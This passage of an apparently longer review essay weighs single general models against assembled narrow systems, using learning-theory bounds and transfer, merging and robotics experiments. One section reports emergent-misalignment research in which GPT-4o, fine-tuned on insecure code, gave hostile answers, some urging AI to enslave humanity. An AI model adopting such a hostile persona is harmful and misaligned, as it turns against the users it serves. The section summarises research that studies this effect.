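These are upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the error is smaller. Maurer and colleagues addressed this problem in one case, where each task is to separate two classes of points with a flat boundary. They compared their upper bound for shared learning with a lower bound on the error of a broad class of methods that learn each task alone. This let them identify the numbers of tasks, examples and dimensions for which sharing helps.

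Maurer and colleagues show that the learner gets close to the best shared representation in H. That representation may still be poor if H is small and the tasks, such as chess and Hindi, have few useful features in common. The bounds do not prove that real tasks share a representation, and they call it a "hope" that some h in H serves all the tasks well.

For the new-skill test, the relevant result is what happens when a task arrives after the representation has been learned. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that with m examples of the new task, the error is roughly

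(1/ν) √((C(H) + T·C(F))/(nT)) + √(C(F)/m)

Once the first term is small, the new task needs only about C(F) examples. With the figures above, that is about 100, compared with roughly 10,100 for a learner that starts from nothing. The number ν measures how diverse the training tasks are. If every training task depended only on the colours in a photograph, the learner would never have to represent shapes correctly, so the training would not help with a new task about shapes. ν would then be close to zero, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

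Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a thousand questions about one collection of photographs, but not for chess positions and Hindi sentences. Maurer and colleagues instead assume that tasks are drawn at random from a common environment. Their guarantee for new tasks is weaker, because the main error term shrinks only as the number of training tasks grows. Ten million chess games would still count as one task, so training on them would give almost no guarantee about Hindi.

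These theorems support shared training, which is different from keeping the skills in one model. A set of 1,000 programs that each had a copy of h and their own f would be a collection, like the hundred fine-tuned copies of one model, but on each task they would make exactly the same errors as a single network with 1,000 outputs.

### The Average Trap

Liao and colleagues argue that a system of specialised agents learns better than a single "monolithic" model. They call their first argument the Average Trap. Let L_k(θ) be the loss, or amount of error, on task k for a model with weights θ, and let θ_k* be the weights that suit that task best. A single model has to use the same θ for every task, so training minimises the average loss Σ α_k L_k(θ), where α_k is the share of task k and the shares add up to 1.

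Close to its lowest point, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl:

L_k(θ) ≈ L_k(θ_k*) + ½ H_k (θ − θ_k*)²

H_k is the curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. There is no term in (θ − θ_k*) alone because the slope is zero at the bottom. If θ_mono is the compromise that training reaches, the single model's average loss exceeds the specialists' by about

Σ (α_k/2) H_k (θ_mono − θ_k*)²

which is positive whenever the tasks have different best weights.

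Suppose two equally common tasks share a single weight θ. The first task's optimum is 0 and its curvature is 1, and the second's optimum is 1 and its curvature is 9. The average loss is ¼θ² + (9/4)(θ − 1)². Its slope is ½θ + (9/2)(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.9. At that value, the first task's loss is 0.405 and the second's is 0.045, for an average penalty of 0.225. The compromise lies close to the second task's optimum because an error of the same size adds nine times as much loss there.

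The arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes that each task has a single best setting of the weights in the region considered. This need not be true of a network with spare capacity and some way of recognising the task. For example, the model could have a second weight and use a + bz, where z is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The first task is then solved best when a = 0, whatever the value of b, and the second when a + b = 1. Each task now has a line of equally good settings, and the two lines cross at a = 0 and b = 1, where the penalty disappears.

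Liao and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the losses of real networks are not simple bowls, but hold that the conclusion survives as long as the tasks have conflicting gradients, meaning that they push the weights in opposing directions. The two-weight model is a counterexample. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the first task pushes a down and the second pushes it up, yet training with small enough steps still ends at zero penalty. Such conflicts therefore do not prove that some loss must remain, though they may slow training or leave a real network with a worse result. Experiments on interference measure how often this happens.

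Nobody has to supply the label z either, because the task is usually clear from the input. A chess position, for example, looks nothing like a Hindi sentence. The router in the system that Liao and colleagues recommend has to identify the task from the input, and a large enough single network could use the same information.

The trap does occur when capacity is short, as it was for the model with one weight. Liao and colleagues expect the penalty to be mild for closely related tasks and to shrink in proportion to their overlap. They also expect it to grow with the number of tasks, but this does not follow from the formula. The shares add up to 1, so the penalty is an average, and adding tasks raises it only if the tasks conflict more. With 1,000 tasks, half like the first one above and half like the second, the penalty is still 0.225.

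The multi-task bounds concern error from having too few examples, which disappears as data become plentiful. The Average Trap instead concerns error that would remain with unlimited data, and Liao and colleagues say they assume abundant data. Breadth should therefore help most when a large network has few examples of each task, and hurt most when a small network has many.

### Low-dimensional data and perfect routing

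The second argument in the same paper concerns the number of examples. Inputs such as photographs have many dimensions, D, but the inputs for one task may vary in only a few ways. Pictures of a cup on a turntable, for example, contain millions of pixels, but a single angle determines all of them. Liao and colleagues therefore suppose that the data for each of K tasks lie on a surface with few dimensions, d. With N examples in total, they put the single learner's error at about N^(−1/D) and each specialist's at about (N/K)^(−1/d). If K = 10, D = 20, d = 2 and N = 100,000, the single learner's error is 0.56 and each specialist's is 0.01.

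The comparison is unfair to the single learner, because the specialists' huge advantage arose from Liao and colleagues letting only the specialists exploit the surfaces on which the data lie. The single learner's rate comes from a theorem about the worst case for data that may fill the whole D-dimensional space, which these data do not, by Liao and colleagues' own definition. (The theorem gives N^(−1/(2+D)), which they later replace with N^(−1/D), but this matters little.) Consider a single learner that stores all 100,000 examples and answers each question with the label of the nearest one. If the labels contain no noise, its error depends on how far away that example is. With 10,000 examples on each two-dimensional surface, the distance is about 10,000^(−1/2), or 0.01, whatever D is. If the surfaces are far apart, the nearest example also belongs to the right task, so one learner with no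 router matches the specialists' rate.

Their comparison also starts by assuming that the router always chooses the right specialist. Later they estimate the expected harm from routing mistakes as the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the harm it does. For a neural network router, the chance grows as √(K/N_router), where K is the number of specialists and N_router is the number of examples used to train the router. With 100 specialists and 10,000 examples, this is 0.1, up to a constant. They conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, at which the gain from finer specialisation balances the harm from routing mistakes. But the term that should fall as specialists are added, K·C/N^(1/d), rises with K. For a fixed d, the formula therefore gives one specialist as the ideal number. The ideal number can exceed one only if dividing the tasks more finely reduces d, an effect the formula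 does not include.

Assuming perfect routing also ignores inputs that have no single right specialist, such as the request for a chess lesson in Hindi. Liao and colleagues handle such tasks by letting agents pass their outputs to other agents in a network, so each agent's errors affect the agents after it. Suppose ten agents work in a row and each doubles any error it receives. The first agent's error is 512 times as large by the end, and the multipliers on all ten agents' errors add up to 1,023. If each agent instead halves the error it receives, as it might by checking earlier work, the multipliers add up to about 2.

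Liao and colleagues then claim that a system of agents outperforms the single model as data or weights increase, provided the total is finite. This claim relies on the same unfair rate for the single learner. It also assumes that the task divides into simpler subtasks and that the connections between agents carry what each one needs. Both assumptions are in dispute when people ask whether an assembled system can do a combined task.

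### The generalist theorem

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a result in the opposite direction. It concerns which differences between situations a language model must preserve to predict text as well as possible. If the model's representation merges two situations instead of keeping them apart, the model makes the same predictions for both. The resulting increase in prediction loss is called the excess loss. It is zero exactly when the merged situations never require different predictions in the training text.

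Suppose a chess position may or may not have an exposed king, and a learner may or may not know the word "fork", with all four combinations equally likely. Text about the position depends only on the king, and the choice of vocabulary depends only on the learner. A chess specialist can ignore the learner's vocabulary and lose nothing on its own task. If it has to choose between "fork" and a plain description of one, it can only guess, and it loses one bit of information each time. A generalist that distinguishes all four combinations loses nothing on either task.

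Dalla Riva proves that a generalist with zero excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks has zero excess loss on each of them. The excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the separate tasks, and none of these can be negative, so if the average is zero, they must all be zero. A specialist that treats situations as identical when another task requires telling them apart must have positive excess loss on that other task.

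This is compatible with the Average Trap because Dalla Riva considers a model with enough capacity to represent any two situations differently if at least one task distinguishes them. Without that capacity, some loss is unavoidable. The theorem is also about the best predictions a representation allows, which training may not find. Dalla Riva confirmed the underlying formula on small collections of text, such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for which every quantity can be calculated. These tests support the mathematics but provide little evidence about frontier models.

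The same mathematics also shows how a general model under pressure to be simple could lose fine distinctions that a specialist would keep. Suppose there is a penalty of β for each bit that a distinction adds to the representation. A distinction between two equally likely cases adds one bit. If it reduces the loss by one bit on one task and has no effect on 999 others, it reduces the average loss across all 1,000 by only 0.001 bits. A specialist in that one task should therefore keep the distinction whenever β is below 1, while a generalist should keep it only when β is below 0.001.

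The theorem compares the generalist with one specialist at a time. A collection with perfect routing could also reach zero excess loss on every separate task, so the generalist can at best tie with it. Success on the separate tasks also doesn't guarantee success on a combination of them. For example, a good lesson might depend on whether the learner is a child, even if nothing in the chess or vocabulary text did. A generalist could represent children and adults identically and still be optimal in training. If its fixed weights cannot distinguish them in any context, no prompt can make it adapt the lesson to the learner.

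### More combinations than examples

The theories so far score each task separately. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) consider texts that require several skills at once. They assume that an unknown process picks a few skills at random from a long list of basic skills and produces a text that a reader needs those skills to understand. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as who feared violence in a sentence where councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that use that skill, and its competence at a set of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that use all of them.

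They do not try to explain how training works. Instead they rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of data. For one family of models the law is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is now the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, since people can continue a sentence in many ways. The other terms are excess loss, which Arora and Goyal treat as a measure of misunderstanding. When D rises from 100 billion to 1 trillion, the last term falls from 0.34 to 0.18. In a very large model, total loss drops by only about 8%, but the part due to misunderstanding is nearly halved.

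Arora and Goyal conclude that a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills. Their argument depends on skills being spread over texts at random. If they are, and the model fails on only a small share of texts, those texts cannot contain most of the examples of many different skills or sets of skills.

The number of combinations makes this result significant. From 1,000 skills, one can choose

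1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

different sets of five. Suppose a training corpus of a trillion tokens consists of a billion texts of 1,000 tokens each. If every text used exactly five skills, the corpus could cover at most 0.012% of the sets. If every text used ten skills, each would contain 252 sets of five, and the corpus could cover about 3%. With 10,000 skills, there are about 100,000 times as many sets. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have learned to handle combinations that it never saw. Arora and Goyal offer this as an argument against the view that everything a language model does was already somewhere in its training text.

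Real texts do not mix skills at random, although the argument assumes they do. Explanations of chess, for example, are presumably much rarer in Hindi than in English. Because competence is an average, a model may do well on most texts but badly on an unusual combination of skills. The theory also assumes that performance on the multiple-choice questions closely follows excess loss. Another difficulty is that a model must find the right skills and use them in the right order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding examples of the separate skills to a prompt can make a model worse at combining them.

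The theory derives competence from the loss on text, so its guarantee would also cover a system assembled from separate programs, if that system predicted the same text equally well. Programs trained on one skill each would probably predict it less well, but that has to be shown separately.

Supporters of assembled systems reply that the 8.25 trillion combinations are possible tasks, and that nobody has to build a separate connection for each. Connecting every pair among 1,000 systems would take 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. If all the systems use one common interface, such as English text or a shared file format, 1,000 links are enough, and any five systems can work together through their five links.

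The reply is right about the wiring, but the systems would still need a coordinator, as Drexler's services do. The coordinator would also face trillions of combinations but have experience of very few, so it would need the same ability to generalise that Arora and Goyal attribute to a language model.

### Applying the theory to the three tests

Theory gives definite answers about the combined-task test only at the extremes. An engineer could cut a general model in half at a middle layer and have the first half send its activations to the second. The result would have the form of an assembled system and produce exactly the same outputs as the original. So if the interface between parts is unrestricted, some assembled system can match the single model on every task. However, the two halves are not narrow systems, because they were trained together.

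At the other extreme, a very limited interface guarantees errors. Suppose a chess engine sends only "knight to f7, 0.64" to a language program, and two positions produce this message for different reasons. A language program that sees nothing else must give the same explanation both times, so it will be wrong at least once. If the engine also sends the position, this proof no longer applies, and the quality of the explanation depends on the language program's own skill at chess. Most practical systems fall between the two extremes, where only experiments can show how well they work.

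The growth test depends on quantities that the theories don't specify. Arora and Goyal predict that as a single model scales up, its competence at combinations of skills will stay close to its competence at separate skills, provided that skills mix at random. Liao and colleagues show that an assembled system's errors may grow or shrink along a chain of agents, depending on how each agent handles the errors it receives. To compare the two arrangements, an experimenter would have to measure both effects on the same tasks.

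Learning theory is most informative about the new-skill test. With the figures used earlier, learning the shared representation from 1,000 tasks takes about C(H) + T·C(F) = 110,000 examples in total. The representation then saves about 10,000 examples on each new task, so the savings match that total after 11 new tasks, up to constants. This holds if the new task uses the shared features, the training tasks were diverse enough to reveal them, and the inputs come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the narrow system is built from scratch. If its builder can start from a copy of the representation, both systems need about 100 examples and the shared model has no advantage.

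## Experiments on whether learning one domain helps another

Learning theory says that shared training helps when tasks need the same features, but only experiments can show which real tasks do. The basic design starts with one trained model. The experimenters make a copy for each domain, train each copy on its own domain with the same settings and amount of data, and test every copy on every domain. Transfer from domain i to domain j is

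Δ_ij = a_ij − a_j

where a_j is the original model's score on domain j and a_ij is the score of the copy that trained on domain i. A negative value means interference. All the copies start from the same weights, so differences between them come from the training domain or from chance.

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes

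A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation)

over the group and makes answers with a positive A more likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. This kind of training builds on what the model can already do some of the time, so a higher score may reflect an old skill coming out and not a new one forming.

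### What else can raise a score

Answer format is the most common confound. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics, code or puzzles. The base version, which had only been pretrained, solved 0.27% of a set of logic-grid puzzles before this training, 21% after mathematics training and 31% after code training. The other version, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, started at 31.5% and hardly changed after either kind of training. The base model could probably solve many of the puzzles from the start but failed to give its answers in a form that the marking program accepted, so much of its improvement was probably not transfer between domains.

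Format effects can also look like interference between domains. Training on CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, cut the base model's score on short programming problems from 70% to 24%, but cut the instruction-tuned model's score only from 83% to 80%. Some of the transfer in this experiment is harder to attribute to format. Mathematics training raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 10% to 25% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

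Pretraining is another confound, because the data may cover one domain far more than another. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. To reduce the effect of format, they continued each run until its accuracy levelled off, and they repeated the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains, but scores in logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output rose meaningfully only after training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which had included plenty of mathematics, code and science. On this account, logic training improves mathematics because the model already has the mathematical skill, and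 almost any practice at reasoning brings it out.

Cheng and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on all six sets together, which gave it 18,000 examples against 3,000 for each specialist. If the mixed model beats a specialist, the extra data may be the reason. But the six specialists also use 18,000 examples in total, so this is the right amount of data for comparing one model with a collection. To test whether breadth weakens a single skill, an experimenter should instead hold the total fixed, so that each added domain leaves fewer examples for the others.

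### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, carried out the basic design on Qwen3-4B-Base, a later Alibaba model with four billion weights. They used 5,000 problems from each of four domains and trained with GRPO for 15 passes through the data. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA (very hard multiple-choice questions in science), knights and knaves for logic, and a mixture of other puzzles. The gains, in percentage points, were:

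| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised the model's score on the logic test from 21% to 97.7%, while the other three kinds of training left it between 26% and 33%. Puzzle scores also rose a lot after training on puzzles and very little after any other training. Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points with all four kinds of training. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Cheng and colleagues, that pretraining had covered mathematics well and these logic problems badly.

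Another experiment on the same starting model supports this reading. Yang and colleagues recorded a score of about 40% on MATH500 at the beginning of training, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the untrained model at 71.6% on the same 500 problems. The weights were practically identical, so the gap must come from prompting, answer extraction and other details of the test. None of Yang and colleagues' copies of the model trained outside mathematics scored above 63%, so training on 5,000 logic problems raised the mathematics score by less than a better test set-up did.

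The science column has a similar weakness. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model started at around 10%, which means it often gave no usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20% and training on logic raised it to 22%, both still below the guessing rate. Puzzle training raised it to 29%, and only science training, at 37%, raised it clearly above the guessing rate.

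Yang and colleagues then trained models on one domain after another. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better than separate specialists, which scored 82.8% and 38.3%. The reverse order gave 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, so the later mathematics training lowered the science score by almost 13 points, to about the guessing rate. Science training also lowered the logic score, by 7.6 points when it came before logic training and by 5.1 points when it came after.

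With three domains, the order mattered even more:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

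The two sequences used the same examples and the same network, yet their averages differ by almost 14 points. Lack of capacity cannot be the cause, because the mixed model learned all three skills at once. The interference came from the order of the training examples. This is some evidence against the claim that conflicting tasks must leave a single model with a lasting penalty, since mixing the examples removed most of the conflict.

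The mixed model also beat the three specialists on average, with a third of their combined weights. That result is fragile because nearly all the lead comes from logic, where the specialist in this comparison scored 88.1%. The logic specialist in the earlier table scored 97.7%, which would put the mixed model slightly behind. The mathematics specialist also scored 66.3% in one set of results and 82.8% in the other, so the two sets were probably tested differently and cannot be combined. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of pretraining, overlapping knowledge and the training method.

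### Chat prompts that improve mathematics

Yin and colleagues separately varied the prompts a model trains on and the way its answers are rewarded, which usually change together. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each time. For mathematics, a program could compare the final answer with the correct one. Open-ended chat has no correct answer, so they used a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences that scores a whole reply. The table gives scores on MATH500, harder competition problems (AIME) and short programming problems (HumanEval), and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's chat replies (AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length).

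| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Imitating chat replies | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

A model that practised chat and never saw a correct answer scored within 0.6 points of one that practised mathematics. The mathematics model kept a small lead on the hardest problems. In programming, both models gained about 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming.

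Yin and colleagues checked whether the gains came from better formatting. They divided the wrong answers on MATH500 into those with faulty reasoning and those with sound reasoning but a badly presented answer. In the untrained model, 26.6% of answers had faulty reasoning and 1.8% had only a format error. After chat training, the figures were 20.0% and 0.8%, so better reasoning accounts for 6.6 of the 7.6 points gained.

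Even so, skill at conversation probably does not help with mathematics. Most of the improvement in mathematics and code was in place after only 1,000 prompts, which is very little material for learning either. More plausibly, several kinds of reward encourage the same habits, such as working carefully through a problem, and these habits let the model use skills it learned in pretraining. The reward model may also have passed on some knowledge, since a network that predicts human preferences can partly distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. Yin and colleagues also raise this possibility.

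The effect of chat training on mathematics depended on the training method. Rewarding the model for its own replies improved its mathematics score, but training it to imitate someone else's replies in 5,000 chat conversations word by word lowered the score by 25 points (last row).

The model in the half-and-half row was trained on the same total number of prompts as each specialist, half from each domain. It kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in conversation. Two specialists would have done slightly better in their own domains, but together they would have needed twice the prompts and twice the weights.

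### Practice at games

Games seem a better test of transfer, because moving a character around a grid gives a model no direct practice at algebra. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, even though the models improved little at the games. This result is easier to explain if practice of almost any kind makes a model better at using abilities it already has than if the benefit comes from skill at games.

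Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GLYPHBENCH*, compared training on games with training on mathematics and code. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, another small Alibaba model, on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then tested each copy three times on the same 3,100 problems from *REASONING GYM*. The copy trained on games solved 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for the copy trained on mathematics, 59.0% for the copy trained on code and 56.0% for the original model. The lead over mathematics was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0.

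That interval covers only the uncertainty of testing one finished model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy once, so a repeat with different random choices might reverse the order. The ranking also depended on how much the models could write. Games came first with a limit of 32,768 tokens, mathematics came first with limits of about 2,000 or 8,000, and the difference was unclear at 16,000. The training materials also differed in variety as well as subject, because a game produces a new situation each time it starts, while the mathematics copy repeated the same 100 problems.

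Part of the improvement may come from the model hitting the token limit less often. The original model hit it in 22.6% of its answers, compared with 6.5% after training on games. A model that finishes more answers will get more right even if its reasoning is no better. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of cut-off answers, so this does not explain why training on games gave the best results.

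On more demanding tests, the benefit disappeared. The model's accuracy in mathematics competitions was 78.6% before practice at games and 78.4% after. On SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix bugs in real software, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a harder version it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Neither change was clearly different from zero. Practice at games made this model better at short reasoning problems, but there is no sign that it improved the model's abilities more broadly.

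### Four specialists averaged into one model

The experiments so far train one network on everything or keep separate copies. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, combined the two. Their purpose was distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" network to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". The students inherited most of their weights from a teacher, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and used a less costly mechanism for handling long texts. For each teacher, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four students on about five billion tokens each, one in mathematics, one in science and engineering, one in code and one in chat. They then averaged the weights:

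θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄

where the λs add up to 1. For comparison, they trained a generalist student on 20 billion tokens of mixed data. The merged model won on most tests:

| Test | Llama, merged | Llama, generalist | Qwen, merged | Qwen, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 54% | 37% | 65% | 63% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 63% | 50% | 78% | 76% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69% | 49% | 67% | 62% |
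| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 21% | 16% | 26% | 19% |

The Qwen comparison is better controlled because the generalist's training data combined the four specialists' mixtures in equal parts, whereas the Llama specialists and generalist were trained on partly different datasets. The margins for Qwen are smaller, but the merged model led on all 14 tests of generated answers. For Llama, the generalist was ahead on one programming test and on a broad test of knowledge.

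Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that the generalist gave fewer updates to the specialised material. This is hard to reconcile with their recipe, in which each domain made up a quarter of the generalist's 20 billion tokens, the same five billion that its specialist received. The domains may instead have interfered with each other during joint training, or averaging may help in itself. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Model soups* that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model can raise its accuracy even when all of them learned the same task. Training four generalists on five billion mixed tokens each and averaging them would distinguish these two explanations. The merged model also had an advantage because Hauzenberger and colleagues chose the λs partly by trying them out on small sets of test tasks.

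Averaging works only because the four specialists have a common ancestor. If the shared starting weights are θ₀ and training adds a change δᵢ to each specialist, the average is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂ + λ₃δ₃ + λ₄δ₄

so the merged model keeps the whole of the ancestor and a fraction of each change. For Qwen, that fraction was 0.20 for mathematics and 0.40 for code. Two networks with different random starting weights have no such common part. The unit that responds to an exposed king in one may occupy the position of a unit for Hindi verbs in the other, and averaging them would normally ruin both.

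Each "specialist" already had nearly all the teacher's abilities before its extra training, so merging combined four general models with different emphases and did not turn a collection of narrow systems into a general model. The experiment does show that skills can develop in complete separation and still work in a single set of weights.

Merging also produced both transfer and interference. The merged Llama student followed instructions better than the chat specialist, but both merged students did worse in science than their own science specialists. Each test covered only one domain, so none measured performance on tasks that need two.

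### Text, images, speech and robot bodies

Mathematics and code are both forms of text. Images and speech share less with text, so competition between them should be stronger. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained more than 250 models, with between 8 million and 30 billion weights, on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and molecules. For a model that learns two kinds, they fitted a formula of this form:

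L = (average loss of two separate models) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the total amount of data. C is the most the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms measure how much they compete. As the model and its data grow, the competition shrinks while C stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that C = 0.1, A = 10 and α = 0.2, with so much data that the last term is negligible. With one billion weights, competition adds 0.16 to the loss, so the mixed model is worse than two separate ones. With ten billion, the two effects cancel. With 100 billion, competition adds only 0.06, and the mixed model is better.

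Aghajanyan and colleagues used their formula to choose a size at which speech and text should help each other, and the 30-billion-weight model they then trained outperformed the corresponding single-purpose models. Because the prediction came before the training, this is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. It also suggests that the interference seen in small networks, such as Gato's weaker Atari scores, may not predict how large ones behave. However, the formula's constants differ for each pair of data types, and some pairs may have so little in common that C, the term for how much they can help each other, is close to zero.

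Shukor and colleagues (2025) later trained 457 models on text and images for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. Models that first processed images in a separate network had no inherent advantage over models that processed text and images in one network from the start. But performance improved considerably with a mixture-of-experts design, which let the model learn different weights for text and images.

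Two robots may have different joints, cameras and controls, so a model's inputs and outputs for one may not suit the other. A similar mismatch led AlphaZero to use a separate network for each game. *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. For laboratories with plenty of data, that model gave no such benefit but a much larger one did, which fits the idea that a model's capacity determines whether broader training helps it.

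The Collaboration also tested transfer directly, using tasks that needed skills found only in recordings from a different robot arm. The large pooled model succeeded about 76% of the time, against 27% for the model without the pooled data. When the experimenters left out the recordings from that other arm, success fell to about 43%. This drop is better evidence of transfer than a general rise in scores, because an improvement in format or habits alone would have remained after the removal. The result is also favourable on the new-skill test, because the robot gained movements that nobody had demonstrated on it.

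Google DeepMind extended this in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a model that uses the same weights to control a two-armed table-top robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. In the company's own tests, the model could do tasks on one machine that it had seen in training only on another. The machines were still similar, since all of them used arms to handle objects in front of a camera.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

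Because a model uses the same weights for different tasks, training it on one can also have unintended effects on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The answers did not mention the flaws, and nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or personal advice. The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

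A copy fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. That copy also stayed normal, so the flawed code alone was not enough either. The two sets of flawed-code examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was harming an unsuspecting user in the original set and helping a teacher in the control. An open Qwen model for programming showed the effect at a much lower rate than GPT-4o.

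Later work supports the explanation that these models learn to act like a harmful character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activations associated with villainous characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour in a fine-tuned one. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the fine-tuned model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, at rates of up to 40%, and found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. It seems that acting like someone who does harm is easier for these networks to learn than doing harm in only one kind of task.

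Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest contrast with a collection. Retraining a chess engine to play badly has no effect on a separate translation system, but the same sort of change to a general model can alter its answers in every domain. The two arrangements therefore behave differently, though this is not an advantage for the general model and does not pass any of the three tests. An assembled system limits the damage only to the extent that its components are separate. If one of them is a general model that coordinates the others, a narrow flaw in its training can affect every task it assigns.

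## Experiments on whether separately learned skills combine

The transfer experiments tested one domain at a time, so they did not measure whether a model can combine separately learned skills. To test this, experimenters train a model on two skills separately, or check that it already has both. They then give it tasks that require both skills together and are absent from the training data.

If a model succeeds at f with probability p_f and at g with probability p_g, and its errors are independent, it should succeed with probability p_f × p_g at a task that needs one skill after the other. With success rates of 90% and 80%, for example, it should succeed 72% of the time. A score far below the product means that the model has both skills but fails to combine them, while a score far above it suggests that the model solves the task in some other way.

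Some tasks only require chaining two skills, f and g, so that the output of f becomes the input of g, while others require a method that neither skill contains. In a chain where f reverses a word and g doubles its last letter, "cat" becomes "tac" and then "tacc". Applying g first gives "ttac", so the solver has to keep track of the order, but it already knows each step.

### Mathematical skills that did not combine

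Suppose a model has separately learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so looking for shared real roots would wrongly suggest that the polynomials have no common factor. The model has to extend the usual procedure for whole numbers, dividing one by the other and carrying on with the remainder, to polynomials.

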